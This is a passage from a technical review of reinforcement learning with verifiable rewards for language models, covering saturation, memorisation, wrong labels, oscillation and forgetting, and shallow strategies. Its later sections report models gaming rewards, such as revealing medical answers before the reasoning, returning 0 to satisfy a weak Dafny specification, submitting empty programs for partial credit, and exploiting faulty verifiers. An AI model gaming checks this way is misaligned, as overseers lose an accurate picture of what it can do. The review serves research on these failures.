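Here r̄ₜ is the average training reward at step t, r̄_max is its maximum, and M(t) is benchmark accuracy at step t. The table shows the results of training on eight mathematics problems, with gains in percentage points. AMC is a set of 40 competition questions, and SCP-Hard is a set of 50 difficult science questions.

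| Model | Saturation step | MATH-500 | AMC | SCP-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 302 | 29.7 | 18.7 | 10.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 170 | 32.1 | 12.7 | 7.0 |
| Llama3.2-3B-Instruct | 55 | 10.8 | 8.8 | 3.9 |

Llama learned its eight training problems much faster than the Qwen models but improved much less on new ones. Rahman and colleagues conclude that Llama memorised answers, and that improving for longer before saturation gives a model time to learn methods that transfer. The contrast was similar among models of 7 and 8 billion parameters: Llama needed at least 512 training problems to improve substantially, whereas the Qwen models did about as well with eight mathematics problems as with 2,048.

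How long a model takes to saturate is an imperfect guide to how much it gains, however. Qwen2.5-1.5B saturated well before its math-specialized counterpart and gained slightly more on MATH-500. (The paper's appendix reports an even larger gain for Qwen2.5-1.5B, 42.6 points.) When the training problems were graph puzzles, an 8-billion-parameter Llama saturated at step 29 and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen at step 150. Llama gained more than Qwen on one of the two kinds of puzzle (10.1 points versus 8.3) but far less on the other (1.8 versus 19.8).

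The comparison also uses model family as a stand-in for knowledge. Qwen2.5-Math was trained on an extra trillion tokens of mathematics, but Qwen and Llama differ in many other ways. For example, only the Llama models were instruction-tuned. The two smaller Qwen models make a fairer comparison because they share an architecture. Of these two, the one trained on the extra mathematics saturated more slowly and gained more on AMC and SCP-Hard.

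Some of Qwen's gains on MATH-500 may come from memorization. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete and answer MATH-500 questions when shown only part of the text, while Llama and another open model, OLMo, could not.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) likewise concluded that Qwen improved on MATH-500 under meaningless rewards because its pre-training data contained test problems. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* found no such sign of memorisation on a newer benchmark. The Qwen models' larger gains on SCP-Hard are therefore better evidence of transfer than their gains on MATH-500.

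### Does learning stop at saturation?

After saturation, the Qwen models in the table gained at most another 1.5 points on MATH-500. By contrast, *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reports that with a single training problem, accuracy on that problem levelled off before step 100, but average test accuracy rose by another 3.4 points between steps 100 and 1,540. With a different training problem, average test accuracy rose by 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000.

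Rahman and colleagues ended their runs at step 496, so they would have missed most of these late gains. They also chose their training problems at random within each difficulty level, whereas the one-example study picked particular problems.

It is less clear what the late gains consist of. *Learning from Saturated Data* (2026) attributes most of the reported improvement from one-example training to better answer formatting rather than better reasoning. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that training on one logic puzzle helped with puzzles of the same type but not with other types. A model can therefore keep improving after saturation without learning a method it can use on other types of problems.

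### Training on wrong answers

If a model fits whatever answer earns the reward, it should learn wrong answers as readily as right ones. Rahman and colleagues tested this with up to 2,048 training problems. For a chosen share of them, they replaced the correct answer with the model's most common wrong answer, so the verifier rewarded that wrong answer.

When up to 30% of the labels were wrong, most models did about as well as with clean labels. The Qwen models still improved on mathematics and science with 70% wrong labels. Llama did noticeably worse on both subjects once half the labels were wrong. So did Qwen on graph puzzles, which are rare in pre-training data. On mathematics, Llama's training reward curve was almost the same however many labels were wrong, which is strong evidence that it was fitting answers without learning how to derive them.

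Qwen may be less tolerant of wrong labels than earlier research suggested. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, examined a dataset of supposedly wrong answers from that research and found that at least 16% were correct. Some were valid alternatives to the official answer, and others were the same answer in a form that the checking program did not recognise. When they removed these and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the remaining wrong answers, it scored 8 to 10 points lower than after training on clean data, and no better than when it earned rewards just for putting an answer in a box. Smaller shares of wrong labels lowered the score less, by 1.5 points when 10% were wrong.

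Rahman and colleagues also relied on an automatic checker to decide which answers were wrong, so some of their "wrong" labels may have been right. This would make Qwen look more robust than it is, but it would not explain why Llama's reward curve hardly changed.

They also tried training without labels, by rewarding each rollout whose answer matched the majority answer. Only the Qwen math models improved. Qwen2.5-3B eventually answered 0 to unrelated science questions, because giving the same answer in every rollout guaranteed the reward. In one rollout, it correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer.

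### Diversity and faithful reasoning

One might expect a model that saturates early to have stopped exploring. To check, Rahman and colleagues had GPT-4o sort 16 responses to each problem into clusters that used the same strategy. They then computed a diversity score from the share pᵢ of responses in each of the K clusters:

diversity = (exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ) − 1) / (K − 1)

Llama scored higher than the Qwen models on the mathematics problems, even after saturation, although it generalised worse. Low diversity therefore does not seem to explain its failure.

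Because the score is divided by K − 1, it measures how evenly the responses are spread across the strategies, not how many strategies there are. A model that splits its responses equally between two strategies gets the maximum score of 1, while one that uses four strategies, with 13 responses in one cluster and one in each of the others, scores only 0.33. The result therefore does not rule out that the Qwen models tried more strategies than Llama.

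The team next measured faithfulness, meaning whether the written reasoning is sufficient to justify the final answer and consistent with it. They used OpenAI's o3 model to label each response as aligned, partially aligned or misaligned. A response with an incorrect answer can still be aligned if its reasoning leads to that answer. The volume rollout that Chen and colleagues describe would score badly despite its correct answer.

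On mathematics, a much smaller share of Llama's correct answers had faithful reasoning than of Qwen's. Faithfulness alone did not separate the models in the other two subjects, because it was high for all of them on science and similar for Qwen and Llama on graph puzzles. In every subject, the diversity score computed only from faithful responses matched the ranking of the models by generalisation. Faithful reasoning therefore helps to predict which models will generalise, but it is not sufficient on its own.

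These measurements come from only eight problems, with 16 rollouts each at every checkpoint. To test the judge, Rahman and colleagues compared o3's labels with those of two other models on a few dozen responses. Cohen's kappa was 0.75 for one model and 0.65 for the other, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A small check by people found only fair agreement. Language models can also agree because they share a bias, such as the tendency Mittal and Arike found to overlook missing steps.

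### Separating mid-training from reasoning traces

Llama may have lacked mathematical knowledge, the habit of reasoning towards an answer, or both. Rahman and colleagues separated these possibilities with a two-by-two experiment on the base Llama3.2-3B model. They mid-trained one copy on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and left another unchanged. They then fine-tuned each copy on 43,500 mathematics problems, once with full reasoning traces and, separately, once with only the final write-up of the solution.

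All four versions went through reinforcement learning under three difficult conditions. The table describes how accuracy on new problems changed.

| Before reinforcement learning | Eight training problems | Majority-vote reward | 70% wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions only | Flat or worse | Flat or worse | Flat or worse |
| Reasoning traces | Modest gain | Modest gain | No meaningful gain |
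| Mid-training, then solutions only | Little or no gain | Little or no gain | Modest gain |
| Mid-training, then reasoning traces | Largest gain | Largest gain | Largest gain |

Mid-training alone was not enough, even though it used about 50 times as many tokens as the reasoning traces. Without mid-training, the traces helped only modestly. Combining the two worked best in every condition, produced the most faithful reasoning, and let the model improve for longer before it plateaued.

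This is the best evidence in the study that a model's earlier training, not just its family, determines how it responds to reinforcement learning. It also fits the earlier contrast between Countdown, where Llama could already do the arithmetic and needed only examples of good habits, and chess, where reasoning traces alone did not help Hwang's models.

The experiment does not fully separate knowledge from reasoning habits. A full trace contains more mathematics than a finished solution, and the version with traces used nearly four times as many tokens during SFT. Web pages about mathematics also contain worked arguments, so mid-training may have taught some reasoning habits along with facts. Faithfulness scores rose with test accuracy, but no run changed faithfulness alone, so higher faithfulness could be a sign of better preparation rather than the cause of the gains.

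The settings also matter. The instruction-tuned Llama gained 10.8 points on MATH-500 from eight problems in the earlier experiment, but as a reference model in this one, it stayed flat or got worse under all three conditions. One known difference is that this experiment allowed responses four times as long.

The two-by-two test covers one 3-billion-parameter model and one subject. *PRISM* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on larger mid-trained models, including an 8-billion-parameter Granite and a 24-billion-parameter Mistral. Their scores on mathematics and programming often kept rising after hundreds of steps. Both also improved on the 2026 AIME, which appeared after their training ended, so they could not have memorised its answers. Larger models therefore don't always saturate early, although the rising scores alone don't establish how much mid-training contributed to the improvement.

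## Oscillation: problems learned and then lost again

A model can keep changing while its accuracy stays flat. If it learns to solve ten problems between two tests and forgets how to solve ten others, it gets the same score both times. If the gains and losses happen at different times, the score rises and falls with no lasting improvement. But test noise alone can produce swings that look real, so a developer has to rule it out before looking for a cause.

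### How large a swing noise can produce

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of an accuracy score s on n problems, with one attempt at each:

SE = √(s(1 − s) / n)

At 20% accuracy, the standard error is √(0.16/30), or 7.3 percentage points, on a 30-problem test such as AIME, and √(0.16/500), or 1.8 points, on a 500-problem test. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, so a score of 20% on the 30-problem test is compatible with a true accuracy of about 6% to 34%.

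The error has two sources. The test contains only some of the problems it could have contained, and the model may answer the same problem correctly on one attempt and incorrectly on the next. With K attempts at each problem, the variance of the score is

Var = (V_problems + V_answers / K) / n

More attempts shrink only the second term. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found that success rates on many benchmarks fit a distribution for which the two terms are equal when K is 1. The table assumes this and gives standard errors in percentage points at 20% accuracy.

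| Source of noise and number of attempts | 30 problems | 500 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Both sources, one attempt | 7.3 | 1.8 |
| Both sources, 16 attempts | 5.3 | 1.3 |
| Answers only, one attempt | 5.2 | 1.3 |
| Answers only, 16 attempts | 1.3 | 0.3 |

A training curve normally uses the same test problems at every checkpoint, so the choice of problems can't cause changes in the curve, and the last two rows apply. But as Wang notes, such a curve doesn't show whether a change would also appear on other problems.

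When a developer compares two checkpoints, both scores are noisy, and the error of the difference is √2 times the error of either score. With one attempt at each of 30 problems, two tests of an unchanged model would differ by more than 14 points about one time in twenty. In *ReSI-Math* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a 2-billion-parameter model scored 16.67% on AIME 2025 before training and 16.67%, 6.67% and 13.33% after three successive stages. These are 5, 5, 2 and 4 correct answers, so chance could easily account for the dip.

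Even with several attempts per problem, scores contain some noise. In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026), one saved model scored 43.8%, 47.5% and 42.9% on AIME 2024 in three evaluations that differed only in random seed, each with eight attempts per problem. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) recommends averaging at least ten runs on tests this small.

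Averaging neighbouring checkpoints also reduces noise. In one of Wang's comparisons of two training runs, averaging five consecutive checkpoints raised the z-score, which measures the size of a difference relative to noise, from 1.7 to 3.5. But averaging would hide a real oscillation that lasted only a few checkpoints, so extra attempts at each checkpoint are better here.

### Correct-set turnover

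The average score can't reveal which problems the model has gained and lost. Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain*, followed individual problems while training Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, a model that handles both images and text, with GRPO. They call a problem mastered when all its rollouts are correct. If M_t is the set of mastered problems at step t, then the share that the model still masters Δ steps later is

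Retention = |M_t ∩ M_{t+Δ}| / |M_t|

Suppose the model masters 100 problems at step 100. Fifty steps later, it has retained 80 of them and mastered 20 new ones. Retention is 80%, but the total is still 100, so the curve looks flat. Qin and colleagues call this simultaneous gain and loss "correct-set turnover."

A model can lose the ability to solve a problem it has mastered because mastered problems form zero-signal groups, which contribute nothing to the update. Updates from other problems still change the parameters that all the problems share, and nothing corrects the drift on a mastered problem until some of its rollouts fail. Even then, the problem provides a signal only if it comes up in another batch, which never happens in a run that goes through the data once.

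Validation accuracy in their GRPO run levelled off after about 100 steps, while the number of problems the model had once solved but now got wrong kept rising. That number can rise even if the model never changes, so the rise doesn't necessarily mean the model is forgetting. If the model solves a problem on 20% of attempts and is tested on it once at each checkpoint, the problem can't count as lost at the first checkpoint, but at the tenth there is a 69% chance that the model has solved it before and gets it wrong this time.

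In 1,275 later reviews of problems that the model appeared to have mastered in training, 269 (21%) produced a mixture of right and wrong answers. With eight rollouts per review, a model with a constant 97% success rate on these problems would produce about the same share of mixed results without forgetting anything. Some of the 269 reviews must therefore involve problems that the model had never fully mastered and had passed the first time by luck.

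An experiment on timing provides better evidence of real forgetting. Starting from one saved model, Qin and colleagues reviewed the same mastered problems either immediately or after a delay of 5, 10, 20 or 40 steps. The longer the delay, the further retention fell below the level achieved with immediate review. Luck in the original labelling would affect both groups equally, so it can't explain a gap that grows with the delay.

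To counter this forgetting, ReMind keeps a queue of mastered problems. Every fifth step, it replaces a tenth of the batch with problems from the queue, and the model attempts them afresh. Problems that the model still solves every time leave the queue, and the rest go back in. Reviews use only about 2% of the training budget, yet average accuracy on eight image-and-text benchmarks rose from 60.25% with GRPO to 64.06% with ReMind. Three more runs with ReMind all scored between 64.1% and 64.3%, though the GRPO figure comes from a single run.

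Preventing forgetting probably accounts for only part of this gain. When Qin and colleagues used the same review budget for randomly chosen problems from earlier in training, whether or not the model had mastered them, accuracy reached 62.92%. So about 2.7 of the 3.81 points came from repeating problems of any kind. But the repetition has to come at the right time. A second full pass through the data with GRPO left validation accuracy fluctuating around 50%, while one pass with ReMind reached 53.9%.

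### Forgetting across checkpoints

In *RLoop*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025) found larger losses in a text-only model. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 17,000 mathematics problems with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. Training reward rose for more than 700 steps, but accuracy on AIME 2024 stopped improving around step 140 and later declined.

For each pair of checkpoints, researchers calculated the share of validation problems that only the later model solved and the share that only the earlier one solved. The second share, the forgetting rate, was often above 10% and reached 35%. Early in training, gains outnumbered losses. Later the losses caught up, and validation accuracy oscillated or fell.

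The model attempted each problem 32 times, few enough for luck to matter. If solving a problem means getting it right at least once, a problem with a 3% success rate per attempt would count as solved in about 62% of tests, so it would often appear to be learned or forgotten when nothing had changed. But this noise would be as large between neighbouring checkpoints as between distant ones, and Zeng and colleagues found the most forgetting between distant ones. The wording of the solutions also differed steadily more as the distance between checkpoints grew.

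To recover what the model had lost, they then collected correct solutions from many earlier checkpoints, kept those to harder problems, and fine-tuned the starting model on them before the next round of reinforcement learning. Across four sets of mathematics problems, average accuracy was 34.4%, compared with 31.5% for ordinary reinforcement learning, and pass@32 was 55.7%, compared with 48.3%. The larger gain in pass@32 suggests that ordinary training had discarded some solutions the model could produce.

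### Interference between problems

An update made for one problem affects another to the extent that their gradients overlap. Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, express the effect of training on solution y to problem x as

Δ log π(y′|x′) ≈ η · A · (g · g′)

The left-hand side is the change in the log-probability of solution y′ to a different problem x′. On the right, η is the learning rate, A is the advantage of y, and g and g′ are the gradients of the two solutions' log-probabilities. Suppose g is (3, 4) and g′ is (1, −2). Their dot product is 3 − 8 = −5, so rewarding y makes y′ less likely. Interference requires gradients that point in partly opposite directions, unlike those of the "unlearnable" problems in the previous section, which barely resembled the gradients of other problems.

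Nguyen, La and colleagues collected correct solutions from the base model and measured how each update changed their probability. As training went on, updates increasingly made these solutions less likely. The model may have learned to solve the same problems in different words, so a drop in pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts, is better evidence that it lost the ability to solve some of them. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, GRPO raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 11.6% to 29.4%, but pass@256 fell from 66.9% to 60.7%.

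Training mostly improved results on problems the base model could already solve fairly reliably. In basic policy-gradient training, the expected push towards a correct solution is proportional to how often the model writes it. Other things being equal, a solution that appears in half of all attempts gets 50 times the push of one that appears in 1%. Common solutions therefore dominate the updates, and any interference from those updates makes rare solutions appear even less often. Nguyen, La and colleagues call this a winner-take-all effect.

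Qwen2.5-Math sometimes solves problems by writing code and sometimes by reasoning in words. Reasoning in words worked better on the training problems, so the model gradually stopped using code. On Minerva, code had initially been more accurate, and performance dropped on the problems the model had solved with code.

Clipping doesn't prevent this kind of loss because it restrains changes only on the rollouts in the current batch. The share of probabilities outside the permitted range stayed steady for those rollouts but kept growing for solutions outside the batch.

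An older paper explains how interference can make learning stop and start. Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019), in *Ray Interference*, analysed a learner with two tasks and one parameter that pulls them in opposite directions. If J₁ and J₂ are the success rates on the two tasks, then the first changes at the rate

dJ₁/dt = 2J₁²(1 − J₁)² − J₁(1 − J₁)J₂(1 − J₂)

and the second follows the same equation with J₁ and J₂ swapped. When J₁ is 0.1 and J₂ is 0.5, the first task changes at a rate of 0.0162 − 0.0225 = −0.0063, while the second improves at 0.1025. The weaker task gets worse until the learner has nearly mastered the stronger one, and by then the weaker task succeeds so rarely that it recovers very slowly. The total score rises, stays flat for a long time and rises again. If the learner instead imitates correct answers, the plateau disappears, because its progress on a task no longer depends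 on already succeeding at it.

Neither paper predicts repeated swings in the score. The winner-take-all effect causes a lasting loss of rare solutions, and ray interference causes plateaus separated by rapid gains. For the score to swing, the model has to start earning rewards on the lost problems again, as it does when it gets worse at a problem it had mastered and then sees that problem again in a later batch.

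### The Echo Trap in agents

On tasks that take several turns, a model's performance may rise during training and then collapse. In *RAGEN*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on three small games: choosing between two slot machines, pushing boxes in Sokoban, and crossing a slippery frozen lake. They also trained a 3-billion-parameter version on WebShop, the simulated online store.

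On the slot-machine task and Sokoban, both PPO and GRPO improved the model at first, but its performance later collapsed. Early in training, the model's slot-machine responses discussed what the machines' names might suggest about their payouts, but later responses repeated the same phrases and conclusions. Wang and colleagues call this the Echo Trap. The model trains on its own text, so a phrase that earned a reward becomes more common in the next round of training data, and other approaches disappear.

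The spread of rewards often narrowed before the average reward fell. With PPO on the frozen lake, the spread dropped sharply at step 40, when performance was still close to its best, and the average collapsed at step 90. The model rarely recovered after a sudden jump in the size of the gradient, which came at step 90 on the frozen lake, step 110 in Sokoban and step 170 on the slot machines.

Training only on the starting positions with the most varied rewards helped. On the frozen lake task with PPO, keeping the most varied 75% postponed the collapse from step 100 to step 140, and keeping only 50% prevented it. Unlike correct-set turnover, the Echo Trap usually produces one rise and one fall. A developer who stops the run at the wrong moment could mistake the fall for half of an oscillation.

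### An illustration with two rules

The following simplified, hypothetical example illustrates how missing knowledge could cause oscillation without forgetting in the usual sense.

Half of the problems are of type 1, which only rule A solves, and half are of type 2, which only rule B solves. The model knows both rules but can't tell the two types apart. It uses rule A with probability q on every problem, so its expected reward is

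0.5 × q + 0.5 × (1 − q) = 0.5

The average reward does not depend on q, so on average the updates don't push the model toward either rule. But individual batches are rarely balanced. If 20 of the 32 problems in a batch are of type 1, rule A earns more reward than rule B and the update raises q. A later batch with mostly type 2 problems lowers it again.

If q drifts from 0.3 to 0.8, accuracy on type 1 rises from 30% to 80% and accuracy on type 2 falls from 70% to 20%. A developer who tracked individual problems would see the model learn many and lose many, while the overall average stayed at 50%. If the test set had more problems of one type, the average would swing too. The updates weaken as q approaches 0 or 1, because nearly all the rollouts for a problem then use the same rule and earn the same reward, so the model may stay near one extreme for a long time.

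A model that could tell the types apart would use the right rule each time and score 1. More practice with either rule wouldn't help a model that can't recognise which one applies. The learner that Schaul and colleagues analysed, by contrast, can see which task it faces, so it eventually masters both.

### Does ignorance cause the swings?

The studies of turnover don't establish that a lack of domain knowledge causes oscillation. Their models already had a fair amount of domain knowledge. Qwen3-VL-8B averaged 57.9% on its eight benchmarks before training, and the Qwen2.5-Math models had extensive mathematical pre-training. None of these studies varied the model's domain knowledge and measured the effect on oscillation, so the link is partly an inference from mechanisms like the one in the toy case.

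Some results do point towards such a link. Qin and colleagues tested a model on 700 validation problems, with 64 attempts at each, before and after GRPO. Accuracy fell on 24.1% of the problems the base model had solved in at most 10% of its attempts, but on only 12.6% of those it had solved in more than 90%. Wang and colleagues found that training remained stable on WebShop, where ordinary knowledge of language and shopping helps. They suggest that Sokoban and the frozen lake are prone to collapse partly because pre-training data contain little about them. However, the WebShop model was also six times as large.

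A learning rate that is too high can cause similar swings, because each update overshoots and undoes earlier progress. To test for this, a developer can resume from a checkpoint saved before the swings, using a learning rate five times lower for five times as many steps.

Stale rollouts, which come from an older version of the model, are another possible cause. Wang and colleagues found that agents learned faster and generalised better when every update used fresh rollouts than when five or ten updates shared one set. If the swings continue when every update uses fresh rollouts, staleness isn't the cause.

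Small groups of rollouts give noisy advantages. With eight rollouts and a true success rate of one half, the group's average is typically off by about 18 percentage points, compared with about six for 64 rollouts. Enlarging the groups while keeping the number of problems in each batch the same tests whether this noise is causing the oscillation. Wang and colleagues instead kept the total number of rollouts fixed, and 32 per problem did worse than four on two unfamiliar games, probably because each batch covered fewer problems.

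A smoother curve after one of these changes doesn't identify the cause, because a lower learning rate or more problems per batch would also reduce the swings in the two-rule case. Average accuracy is more informative. If it begins to climb once the swings subside, the settings were probably holding the model back. If it stays flat while some types of problem still improve at the expense of others, the model may be unable to tell those types apart. The developer can check by fine-tuning one copy of the model on examples that teach the distinction and another on the same amount of unrelated data, then repeating the reinforcement learning on both with identical settings.

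## How shallow strategies come to be rewarded

In the two-rule example, each rule really solves half of the problems. A model that knows little about a domain may instead settle on a method that works only by luck or because of an accidental pattern in how the problems are written. If the method is right often enough, training reinforces it, and the reward levels off at the method's success rate.

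### What counts as a shallow strategy

A shallow strategy reaches rewarded answers without using the structure of the problem, and it fails when surface features change. The structure is whatever determines the correct answer, such as the rules of chess and the position of the pieces. Surface features, such as notation, names or the order of the options, can change without affecting how the answer follows from the problem.

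Picking whichever chess move carries the # for checkmate is a shallow strategy, as is the two-branch shortcut on star graphs.

Other ways of earning the same reward are easy to confuse with a shallow strategy:

| Way of earning the reward | Chess example | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow strategy | Choose the move marked # | The notation drops the mark |
| Legitimate heuristic | Look first at moves that give check | The best move is a quiet one |
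| Memorised answer | Recall the solution to a known puzzle | The position is new |
| Exploiting a faulty verifier | Write a bad move that the checker misreads as the best one | Someone fixes the checker |

A heuristic can be legitimate even if it is wrong more often than a shallow strategy, because it relies on something true about the game and still works when the notation changes. Exploiting a verifier differs from the other three because it earns reward for a wrong answer. Testers can catch some of these exploits by renaming the objects in a problem.

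A reward based only on the final answer does not distinguish a shallow strategy from a sound one. Two rollouts with the same final answer earn the same reward and, if they are in the same group, the same advantage. This is how flawed reasoning about the volume of a prism earned full credit. The two strategies earn different average rewards only if one succeeds more often over many attempts, and that difference affects training only if the model uses both often enough.

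### The competition in numbers

Suppose a model uses a shallow strategy in 95% of its attempts and is right in 30% of those. It uses a sound strategy in 0.1% of attempts and is right in 90% of those. The remaining 4.9% of attempts use neither strategy and always fail. A lack of domain knowledge can easily make a sound strategy this rare. If a solution needs five steps and the model has an independent 25% chance of getting each one right, it completes all five in about 0.1% of attempts.

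The shallow strategy produces rewarded answers in 28.5% of all attempts (0.95 × 0.30), and the sound one in 0.09% (0.001 × 0.90). The average reward is therefore 0.286, with a standard deviation of 0.452. Each strategy's average advantage is its success rate minus the average reward, divided by the standard deviation.

| Strategy | Share of attempts | Success rate | Share of rewarded attempts | Average advantage |
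|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow | 95% | 30% | 99.7% | +0.03 |
| Sound | 0.1% | 90% | 0.3% | +1.36 |
| Neither | 4.9% | 0% | 0% | −0.63 |

More than 99% of the rewarded attempts are shallow, yet the sound strategy has an advantage more than 40 times as large, so with unlimited sampling it would overtake the shallow one. If an idealised update multiplied each strategy's probability by exp(0.1 × average advantage) and then rescaled the probabilities to sum to one, this would take about 54 updates.

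Real training uses a small sample. With the 512 rollouts per step that DeepSeek-R1 used, 60% of steps would contain no sound attempt. A sound attempt that succeeds gets the same advantage as any lucky shallow attempt in its group, so training favors the shallow strategy because the model almost never tries the sound one.

The winner-take-all effect also works against the sound strategy. Multiplying each strategy's average advantage by its share of attempts gives an average push of 0.030 for the shallow strategy and 0.0014 for the sound one, a ratio of about 22 to 1. Even with unlimited sampling, the sound strategy's share of attempts would therefore fall at first, while the shallow strategy replaced the useless attempts, and would recover only later.

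When no attempt in a group uses the sound strategy, the update can make that strategy even rarer. For example, a group of eight might contain seven shallow attempts, two of them correct, and one attempt that uses neither strategy and fails. Each correct attempt has an advantage of +1.73 and each incorrect one −0.58, so the shallow attempts' advantages sum to 2 × 1.73 − 5 × 0.58, or about +0.58. The update therefore raises the probability of the shallow strategy. It doesn't act on the sound strategy directly, but because probabilities must sum to one, the sound strategy's probability can fall as the shallow strategy's rises.

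If the update multiplies the shallow strategy's weight by 1.05 and divides the weight of the useless attempts by 1.05, the sound strategy falls from 0.100% to 0.096%. Ten such updates would lower it to 0.063%, so a sound attempt would occur about once in 1,600 attempts on average instead of once in 1,000. The decline slows once nearly every attempt is shallow, because the advantages within an all-shallow group cancel out. In a real network, the strategies also share parameters, so the interference that Nguyen, La and colleagues measured can reduce the sound strategy's probability further.

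Demonstrations can change the outcome by making the sound strategy more common before reinforcement learning starts. If SFT raised the sound strategy to 10% of attempts by replacing shallow ones, it would account for 26% of rewarded attempts and appear in 57% of groups of eight.

### Answers that a model can guess

Multiple-choice questions let a model that lacks domain knowledge avoid most zero-signal groups. A model that picks at random among five options is right 20% of the time, so 83% of its groups of eight contain both right and wrong answers. But these rollouts pass by chance, so each update reinforces whatever the model wrote before a correct guess.

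If the correct letters are evenly distributed, the reward stays near 20%. If C is instead the correct answer to 40% of the questions, the updates will favour C, and the reward will climb from 20% to 40% without the model learning anything about the subject. Once every rollout answers C, only zero-signal groups remain. The reward curve looks like that of a model that learned some of the subject and then reached its limit.

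In *Med-RLVR*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) used PPO to train the base version of Qwen2.5-3B on 10,178 multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams. Each question had more than four options, and the model saw no worked explanations. The model had to put its reasoning inside one pair of tags and its answer inside another. In that format, a correct letter earned a reward of 1 and a wrong letter earned 0. An invalid format earned −1.

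They describe six stages in the model's behaviour:

1. It gave brief answers that ignored the format.
2. It followed the format but wrote too much.
3. It followed the format and reasoned more concisely.
4. It announced the answer at the start of its reasoning and wrote much less.
5. It moved step-by-step reasoning in front of the tags meant to contain it.
6. It put concise reasoning back inside the tags, although some responses still gave the answer away early.

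The early stages are consistent with the reward rule, since a model that knows little medicine can gain a full point just by fixing its format. Zhang and colleagues call the fourth stage reward hacking and suspect that the short list of options caused it, because they had not seen it reported in mathematics or coding. When they penalised it, the model found other ways to reveal the answer early. A larger, 7-billion-parameter Qwen model behaved similarly. They never saw the model check its own work.

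When a model states its answer before its reasoning, the written reasoning cannot have produced the answer, so a reader learns little from it about how the model chose. This order does not prove that the strategy is shallow, since a doctor may also recognise a condition at once and explain it afterwards.

The test results suggest that the model learned more than shortcuts. It did about as well as an SFT model on new questions from the same exams, and about eight percentage points better on 818 health questions from a different benchmark, a gap well beyond the noise expected on a test of this size. But the SFT model had learned to answer with only a letter, so some of the gap may come from the other model writing any reasoning at all. The description of the stages is based on example responses, and Zhang and colleagues did not measure how many correct answers came from shortcuts.

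### Partial credit in a program-verification run

When almost every attempt fails, a common remedy is to give partial credit for incomplete solutions. Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, used partial credit to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to write programs in Dafny. In Dafny, a programmer writes a formal specification of what the code must do, and a tool tries to prove that the code meets it.

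A program earned 1.0 if the tool verified it, 0.1 if it compiled but failed verification, and 0 otherwise. A separate check gave no reward to programs that altered the specification or switched off verification. Tan trained on 618 tasks with eight rollouts each and tested on another 265.

The average reward on the test tasks started at 0.022, peaked at 0.581 at step 430 and ended at 0.539. Programs that compile but fail verification earn partial credit, so these numbers are not success rates. A reward of 0.022 could mean that 2.2% of programs passed verification, or that 22% compiled and none passed. At the peak, between 53% and 58% must have passed.

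Tan then read the programs written for five test tasks at successive checkpoints. The verified ones were often very short, and the model was converging on a few repeated templates. One task was about packing cowbells into boxes, but its specification required only that the result not be negative. The model's program returned 0, and the tool verified it. Another task asked for the area left on a farm, and the model called a function already in the prompt that computed it.

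Tan calls both cases specification hacking, but they differ under the definitions above. Returning 0 exploits a faulty verifier, because the specification is part of the check and accepts a wrong answer. Calling the supplied function gives the right answer, as a sensible programmer might, but the method fails when the function is missing from the prompt. Only five tasks were inspected, so it is unknown how much of the 0.581 came from either behavior.

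The model also converged on templates that compiled without passing verification. A simple calculation shows why partial credit attracts a weak model to them. A template that always compiles and never passes earns 0.1. If a serious attempt passes with probability v and compiles with probability b, it earns on average

v + 0.1(b − v)

For a model with v = 0.02 and b = 0.30, a serious attempt earns 0.048, less than half as much as the template. If b stays the same, serious attempts earn more than the template once v exceeds about 0.08. The same partial credit can therefore hold back a model that knows little without harming one that knows more.

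Dividing by the standard deviation makes the problem worse, as it did with the formatting reward in the chess runs. If every other program in a group fails completely, one that only compiles gets the same advantage as a verified one would.

To remove the faulty tasks, Tan had Claude Opus 4.5 rate a larger collection for difficulty, how faithfully the specification matched the task, and how much it gave away. Filtering on these ratings left 1,149 of 2,334 tasks. In a new run on the filtered tasks, the test reward rose from 0.003 to 0.247 at step 120, then fell to 0.097 by step 150. Comparing the two runs doesn't show how much of the first run's gain came from hacking, because the new tasks were also harder and came from more varied sources, and the model had to answer in a different format.

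In a third run, a larger model, Qwen3-30B, had up to four attempts at each task and received the tool's error messages after each failure. In 52.5% of the training attempts whose first program failed, the model later submitted an empty or nearly empty program. In one example, its first program contained a sensible loop that the tool could not verify, and its second contained almost nothing. Both compiled, so both received a reward of 0.1.

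### Flaws that matter more as the reward rises

A small error rate in the verifier can be harmless early in training but serious later. In *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report*, Washbourne, Iyer and colleagues (2026) draw on their experience training a reasoning model at the company Zyphra. They write that small verifier errors, incomplete tests for code and skewed answer distributions can dominate the remaining learning signal near saturation.

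The reason is zero-signal groups. Suppose 2% of training problems have a wrong reference answer, and the model gives that wrong answer in half its attempts at them. For groups of eight, the next table shows the share of mixed-reward groups that come from these faulty problems as the model improves on the others.

| Success rate on sound problems | Share of useful groups from faulty problems |
|---|---|
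| 50% | 2% |
| 99% | 21% |
| 99.9% | 72% |

The sound problems no longer provide a signal but the faulty ones still do, so a model that keeps training at this point learns mostly to reproduce errors.

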